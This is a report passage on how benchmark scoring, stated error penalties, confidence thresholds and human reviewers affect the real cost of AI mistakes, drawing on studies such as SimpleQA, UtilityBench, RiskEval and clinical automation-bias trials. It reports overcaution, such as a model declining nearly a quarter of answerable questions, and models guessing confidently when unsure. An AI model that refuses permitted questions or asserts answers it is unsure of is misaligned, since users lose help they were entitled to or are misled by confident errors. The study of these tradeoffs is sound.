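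The experiment used one reviewing model, planted errors and costs written into the instructions, so it can't show how often a tired caseworker or a hurried lawyer would skip a check. In one case, review was also unnecessary. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, too low to justify checking its work at those stakes. In a separate comparison on 20 briefs, the reviewer checked every figure and corrected nothing, and drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

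## Do benchmark scores predict performance when errors differ in cost?

A reviewer deciding how long to check a draft needs to know how often the model makes mistakes that matter, but developers most readily publish accuracy on a benchmark. In the benefits example, which used made-up numbers, models A and B had the same accuracy but did very different amounts of damage. Results for real models show that accuracy can mislead in a similar way, mostly because it counts a wrong answer the same as no answer.

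### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark rewards guessing if it gives no credit for declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best strategy on such a test, however low the model's confidence.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, found that only one of ten influential benchmarks, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so a model may still score lower for admitting uncertainty than for giving an answer that is partly wrong. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so a change that makes a model guess less can appear to make it worse.

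Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about mostly obscure facts, such as the years a particular politician was vice president. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer does even a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, GPT-5-mini is the better model.

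### Telling the model how the test is scored

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an "open rubric" to each question, a statement of how the evaluator will score mistakes and abstentions. For example, the rubric might offer 75% credit for declining, which sets the same 75% confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. If there is no penalty, the rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was originally lower because it guessed less often rather than because it lacked knowledge.

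The main case study tested four leading models of late 2025 on the same 4,326 questions. The table shows their results without a rubric. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report, so they are accurate to about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
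| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four models, by 12 points, but it ranks second when the scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on both measures because it had the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones. Someone who only wanted to pick the best model could have relied on accuracy.

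Kalai and colleagues then added rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models declined to answer more often each time the required confidence rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The case study also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they disagree. Without a rubric, this lowered every model's accuracy. Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%, and a developer who looked only at that number would drop the idea. But if a wrong answer costs 1, the same change raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. With open rubrics, double-checking improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (When there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead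 of declining.)

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without a rubric is closer to ordinary use. Their rubrics also apply one penalty to a whole test, although, as they point out, inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

### Giving each question its own error cost

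UtilityBench, the benchmark by Lei and colleagues, tries to deal with this by setting a separate penalty for each question. The researchers showed language models four questions at a time and asked them to pick the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm if an ordinary adult relied on it. They did this for 18,750 groups of questions, bringing in extra models when the first ones disagreed, and used a statistical model to convert the choices into a penalty for each of the 15,000 questions.

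This method measures the costs relative to each other but not relative to the benefit of a right answer. Lei and colleagues set the median cost at 2, citing research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The costs then run from 0.07 to 105, with an average of 5.1. If they had set the median at 4, every cost would have doubled, and cautious models would have done better.

To check the ranking, 25 master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ranking of which mistakes are worse broadly matched the language models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.71. But both rankings were based on imagined harm, without information about who would rely on the answer or whether anyone would catch the mistake first.

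If a question has an answer, a model should give one when its confidence is at least (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*), where *L* is the error cost and *C* is the penalty for a needless refusal, here 2. One question asks when a piece of evidence is hearsay, and its error cost is 4.77, so a model should answer if it is at least 48% sure. At the median error cost of 2, the threshold is zero, so for about half the questions, a model that knows there is an answer should guess however unsure it is, as it would on an ordinary benchmark.

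Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and told each one to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right, the most of any model, but its utility score was 0.730 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 61.7% right and had the highest utility score, 0.823.

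### Was it the refusals or the costs?

The UtilityBench results don't necessarily show that GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes are more harmful than Gemini's. Half of the benchmark's questions have no definite answer, often because they leave out something essential, and the right response is to decline. One of these asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, without giving a diagnosis. Sol recommended propranolol, and Gemini declined.

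Giving every error the same penalty is one way to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of unequal penalties. The table uses a penalty of 2 and Lei and colleagues' published answer rates. A right answer or a correct refusal still earns 1, and a needless refusal still loses 2.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.3% | 15.6% |
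| Answerable questions: declined | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Unanswerable questions: declined | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered anyway | 37.6% | 8.1% |
| Points per 100 answerable questions | 25 | −15 |
| Points per 100 unanswerable questions | −13 | 76 |
| Average points per 100 questions | 6 | 30 |

Gemini is still well ahead, so its lead doesn't depend on the costs varying. The lead comes entirely from the unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, Sol is 40 points ahead because Gemini declined nearly a quarter of them, including the hearsay question, which asks for a standard legal definition. Declining so many answerable questions would be worthwhile only if the average error cost were above about 7.9, which is well above the benchmark's average.

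The severity of errors does make some difference. Lei and colleagues found that Sol's willingness to answer helped it in subjects where mistakes were minor and hurt it in subjects where they were serious. But the headline comparison between 75.0% accuracy and a utility score of 0.730 mixes this effect with a much larger one, because the accuracy figure covers only answerable questions, which make up half of the test.

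A deployer would therefore need to know what share of its questions are unanswerable. If each error carries a penalty of 2, Sol is the better choice when that share is below about 31%. If the penalty is 5, that threshold falls to about 10%. A benefits agency where one file in five lacks the information needed for a decision should prefer Sol when the penalty is 2 and Gemini when it is 5.

Lei and colleagues also recalculated the scores with the penalty for needless refusals, *C*, set at values from 0 to 64. The ranking of the 20 models hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, began to shift noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16. High values, which favour Sol, suit an office where nobody is available to take over a declined question, because each refusal does more harm there.

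### How often models guess when they don't know

A separate benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures guessing directly. It began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

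Scores have improved a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only about 59% right, but it gets about 5% wrong and declines most of the rest. Fable 5.1 is the better model if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

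Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). People can easily misread it, because it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined, rather than how often the model is wrong overall. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 50%, although it makes more than four times as many mistakes.

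Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October version, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Fable 5.1's accuracy and main score imply a rate of about 69%. OpenAI's models have also guessed a lot. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. Sol's figure fits its behaviour on UtilityBench, where it answered more than a third of the questions it should have declined.

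A low rate doesn't show that a model answers many questions correctly, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

A developer's figure can also have the same name as another company's but a very different value. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its launch announcement within hours, from 4.2% to 2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis measured 51% and 92% for models with those names, so the two companies can't have been measuring the same thing. If a hospital used OpenAI's 2% as the error rate of its drafts when deciding how long doctors should spend checking them, the doctors might check far too little.

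### Grading clinical errors by harm

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test whether a model can recall facts, whereas an AI tool that writes clinical notes is given the facts and may misstate them or leave them out. In Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of such notes, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, but only about 0.65% contained one that could have affected diagnosis or care. A tool that hallucinated in only 1% of sentences would produce about a third fewer hallucinations, but if 80% of them could affect diagnosis or care, 0.8% of its sentences would contain a potentially harmful one.

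Sorting errors into serious and minor is enough to reveal that difference. A finer scale, such as the 0-to-5 ratings physicians gave to errors in AI-drafted visit notes, ranks errors by severity, but someone still has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one serious one. Five errors rated 1 add up to the same total as one error rated 5, but a hospital might reasonably think the single error much worse, particularly if a 1 means a clumsy phrase and a 5 means a missed allergy.

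### What accuracy does predict

A model that is more accurate on one set of questions will usually be more accurate on others of the same kind. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991. Those scores subtract wrong answers, so they don't measure accuracy alone. The correlation shows that a benchmark can measure a model's performance very consistently, but not that its questions resemble the ones a caseworker asks.

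In the published UtilityBench results for 20 models, accuracy on answerable questions barely predicts the utility score, with a correlation of only 0.13. The share of unanswerable questions that a model declines has a correlation of 0.76. The share of all 15,000 questions that a model handles correctly, whether by answering or by declining, is the best predictor of the three, with a correlation of 0.87, even though it counts every mistake equally.

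Evaluators can remove most of the difference between accuracy and utility on this benchmark by including questions without an answer and giving credit for declining them. They can still use a single, simple score, because they don't have to estimate how harmful any mistake would be. The 0.87 somewhat overstates how well that score tracks utility, because both measures come from the same answers to the same questions, and a different mix of questions could weaken the relationship.

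More reasoning doesn't reliably raise a model's utility score, even when it raises accuracy. When Lei and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning for MiMo V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60.5% to 73.7%. But it also answered many more of the unanswerable ones, and its utility score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy rose by 18 points and utility hardly changed.

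For some pairs of models, the ranking still depends on how much an error costs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 each handled about 70% of the UtilityBench questions correctly, but Haiku rarely declined an answerable question, while GPT-5 declined 14% of them and made fewer mistakes as a result. Haiku scores slightly higher if every error costs 2, and GPT-5 scores higher once the cost passes about 2.7. With the benchmark's own costs, GPT-5 leads 0.735 to 0.668. An agency that put the cost of a wrong answer at 2 would choose Haiku, and one that put it at 4 would choose GPT-5, but neither could make that choice from accuracy alone.

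## Do models change what they assert when told the stakes?

An agency wouldn't have to choose between a model that answers readily and one that often abstains if a single model could adjust to the penalty for a wrong answer. When a wrong answer loses 10 times what a right one gains, the confidence threshold for answering is 91%. When it loses 100 times the gain, the threshold is 99%. A model that applied the right threshold whenever a prompt stated the penalty would meet an accuracy standard that depends on the decision, and the deployer would only have to describe the stakes.

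### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for replying "ABSTAIN", and deducts 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The model must also state its confidence. The questions came from a set of school maths problems, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

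The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But they failed to act on that confidence. Wang and colleagues then instructed them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

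Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got much the same result from 11 leading models on school maths, medical exam questions and GPQA, with penalties from 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question, while one that declines everything loses nothing.

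Models can handle a bet like this when they don't also have to answer a question. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 an extreme version in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models could never gain by answering. They declined only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA questions, but 93% to 99% of the time when the same bet came without a question.

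Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate prompts, one each for an answer, a confidence estimate and a decision. With a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05, and the average for all six models from −3.47 to −1.31. The models would still have done better by declining every question. Listing the three steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help, and when the penalty for mistakes was low, splitting the task slightly lowered the average score.

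### Abstaining more without following the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that when a model says "I don't know" more often after a deployer adds a warning about stakes, it may be responding only to the permission to abstain. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) on 500 short factual questions. The prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold.

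With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

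A model with unusual confidence levels could follow the threshold without this showing in the average rates, so Moon also compared decisions on individual questions. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold itself changes its confidence. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%.

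Moon also showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. If that probability is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, at 0.18, when the prompt described a quiz in general terms with no question or answer, which fits what Wu and colleagues found.

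Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when Moon supplied the probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Evidence that confidence does affect abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence does influence whether it answers. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The lower a model's original confidence, the more likely it was to abstain. In GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times the effect of question difficulty.

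To test whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. They shifted these towards the pattern associated with either high-confidence or low-confidence answers. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

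They also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed it exactly. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered them all. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%. For DeepSeek, that threshold was about 76%, close to the correct 80%.

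Kumaran and colleagues got these results under favourable conditions. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Gemma barely abstained with the original threshold prompt, so they generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A deployer who writes one prompt and doesn't test it could easily end up with one that has as little effect as the original had on Gemma.

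More abstention also doesn't necessarily leave the user better off. The option to abstain cut GPT-4o's wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%, but it also cut its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. This helps the user only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings of Kumaran and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are partly compatible, because a model can tend to decline the questions on which its confidence is lowest without adjusting to the confidence level the prompt requires. It is harder to explain why stating the stakes changed how often models abstained in some studies but not in others.

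Model size explains some of the difference in results. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested mostly declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, though not often enough. Moon gave four small models the same wording and similar questions, and none declined detectably more often at 90% than at 75%. But size can't explain all of the difference, because the large models in RiskEval hardly changed their behavior either.

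Wording probably matters more. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage, as did Kalai and colleagues, whereas RiskEval gave only the points, so the model had to calculate that a penalty of 10 means a 91% threshold. RiskEval's prompt also contained a request for "your best answer" right after the scoring rules, which may have encouraged the models to answer. In Moon's tests, stating the rule as points made little difference (24% abstention, against 20% for the original wording), but two other paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced 35% and 10%. A line that allowed "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold produced 55%. An agency could therefore change a model's caution far more by tidying up its prompt than by doubling the stated penalty.

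The tasks differed too. Models rarely make mistakes on school maths, so there is little reason to decline unless the penalty is very high. Most models were wrong most of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, so answering everything at a penalty of 100 was a failure. Kumaran and colleagues also made the models reply with a single number and no written reasoning. They leave open whether confidence controls abstention the same way when a model reasons before answering. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no advantage and could be among the least responsive to penalties.

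Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count abstentions. Moon mainly used another language model to judge whether a reply had in effect declined to answer. A simpler method checks the first sentence for a phrase such as "I don't know", and counts a reply that avoids the question in other words as a wrong answer. For one model, the first method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second counted 1%. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by giving abstention its own number, but few real uses allow that.

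Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may adjust better to stated stakes. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of guessing on AA-Omniscience shows that a leading model can abstain readily. But that benchmark keeps the penalty for wrong answers fixed, so it doesn't show whether the model would be more careful with an asylum claim than with a trivia question.

### Training caution into a model

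Training might make a model cautious even if prompts don't. Developers often train models on maths and similar tasks by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They used it to train several copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on competition maths, with a different penalty for each copy.

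| Penalty used in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The copy trained with a penalty of 1 avoided nearly half of the mistakes and lost only one right answer in a hundred questions. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 avoided another 3.5 wrong answers but lost about 25 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right one does good. Too high a penalty can also stop a model from answering at all, as happened on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20.

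Each of these copies has a fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained copies. A model trained on just the average penalty did slightly better. With this method, a deployer handling both routine letters and benefit refusals would need a separate copy of the model for each.

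Trained caution can also disappear after a trivial change to the prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, when it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same line removed its caution.

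Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared several ways of training Qwen3-14B with a penalty that depended on the stated threshold. None gave a consistent improvement, and the differences between methods changed direction from one training run to the next. They point out that this kind of training compares several replies to the same question. If all of the replies attempt an answer, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from the comparison.

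### Setting the threshold outside the model

A deployer can use software, rather than the model, to apply a threshold. The software withholds any answer whose estimated probability of being right is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase the number of answers released, however the prompt is worded. One model could serve many decisions, each with its own threshold.

Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the confidence models stated in RiskEval. The table shows scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Each score is the points per question divided by one plus the penalty, so that large penalties don't dominate the average. A model that declines every question scores 0.

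| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The outside threshold improved the ten models' scores by between 0.31 and 0.69, but every model would still have scored higher by declining every question. GPT-5-nano came closest to matching that score, largely because it stated low confidence, so the rule withheld nearly all of its wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence was off by an average of 73 percentage points, and many of its wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. Averaged over all the penalties, including the small ones, Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to score above 0, at 0.005.

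An outside threshold is therefore only as good as the probabilities it uses. To improve those probabilities, Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 example answers to judge whether an answer was right, then calibrated it on another 500 questions. They compared this "selector" with the original model's judgement of its own answers, calibrated in the same way. The table gives results for 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

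| Method | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Outside threshold, model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Outside threshold, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector released more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong, so it was both stricter than the prompt and better at telling good answers from bad ones. It also took less time to train, at 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 attempts to train the model itself.

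The selector did much worse when Terven and colleagues applied it, without recalibration, to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 65%, only 54% of the released answers were right, and at 85%, only 66% were. Overall, it scored worse than it would have by declining every question, though the automatic grading marked some correct answers wrong.

Moon found a similar failure when an outside threshold of 75% was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, PopQA. The threshold released 29% of the answers and scored worse than never answering. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to the first set, it was too cautious but did not score worse than never answering. Answers with the same level of confidence can be right less often on harder questions, just as the benefit tools' flags are less reliable where fewer claimants are ineligible. The software cannot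 detect this unless somebody checks new answers.

That checking requires enough graded answers. In Moon's tests on OLMo 3 7B, a 75% threshold calibrated on 100 graded answers did worse than never answering, and one calibrated on 200 did slightly better. At 90%, even 2,540 graded answers weren't enough. An agency is most likely to want a 90% threshold when mistakes are very harmful, which is also when it needs the most evidence that the threshold works.

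Training sometimes works better than an outside threshold. On maths, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained copies with a threshold on the stated confidence of another model, one trained to report its confidence well. The copies scored higher whenever mistakes carried a penalty, especially a large one. A deployer with one high-stakes use and plenty of examples might do best with a model trained for that use, and could still add an outside threshold in case a prompt accidentally switches off the model's caution.

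All these methods suit short answers that software can release or withhold, but they are harder to apply to a summary of an asylum interview. If the software removed every sentence less than 90% likely to be right, it might delete a confused account of detention, and the caseworker would never know that the applicant had mentioned it. Marking the doubtful sentence and linking it to the transcript would keep the information, but the caseworker would have to notice the mark and check the transcript.

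## How often do people catch AI errors before acting on them?

Safeguards that leave the final check to a person, such as marking doubtful sentences, depend on how often people catch mistakes. To measure this, researchers give people AI outputs with known errors and record what they decide. Many of these studies test doctors, who often miss a large share of the errors.

A doctor who gets a case wrong after bad advice might have got it wrong anyway. Measuring the harm the advice did requires a comparison with doctors who didn't see it, which several of the experiments lack.

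### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

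| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

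The radiologists were given a suggestion with every image, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have misrated the same images without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

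Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% when working alone but only 39% when working with the AI. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully where a tool has marked nothing, so they may also miss what an AI summary leaves out.

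### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

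The physicians with unaltered recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group got only about 62% of the other cases right, and the errors would have caused a wrong diagnosis in nearly three in ten of those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

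*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI system whose advice they can't see. In this Spanish experiment, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations, while in the others it produced suggestions without showing them.

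When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 38.8% of those where the doctor couldn't. So about 70% of the matches would probably have happened without the doctor seeing the suggestion. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (*P* = 0.09). Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and the paper lists the assistant's maker among its affiliations. Overall, the assistant seems to have helped, raising the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%.

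People also over-trust advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. An institution that treats an AI draft like a trainee's memo may therefore be making a realistic comparison, but reviewers miss errors in memos too.

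Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The trial didn't establish whether the physicians dismissed good suggestions or wrote poor prompts. A reviewer who rejects every output catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool, so experiments on error detection should also count how often people reject correct outputs.

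### Missing an error without acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts would catch an AI system's errors. The system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the changes.

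The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% compared with 40%).

The usefulness of a reviewer with those detection rates would depend on how often the outputs are wrong. The table applies the 44% and 10% rates to 1,000 outputs.

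| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs disputed | Share of disputes that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 132 | 168 | 70 | 65% |
| 10% | 44 | 56 | 90 | 33% |
| 2% | 9 | 11 | 98 | 8% |

When 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer disputes 11 correct outputs for every error they catch. People who find that most of their objections are mistaken may start to object less, so they could catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves.

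Missing an error did little damage in this experiment because the experts had already recorded their own ratings. Of the 312 ratings where EduPanel's score was a planted error, the experts revised 21%. About 11 ratings, or 17% of those revisions, moved towards the wrong score. The experts also revised only 17% of their ratings where EduPanel was right.

An institution might therefore keep many errors out of its decisions by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Dong and colleagues didn't compare this with showing the AI's score first, so the experts' reluctance to revise could have other causes. Caseworkers who had to record a judgment first would also need to read the whole transcript, which would take up most of the time that AI summaries save.

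Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two tend to miss different errors. If each misses 56% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 31% of errors will get past both. But people with similar training can have the same gaps in their knowledge. One of the videos put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but EduPanel flagged the mistake.

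### What makes an error easier to catch

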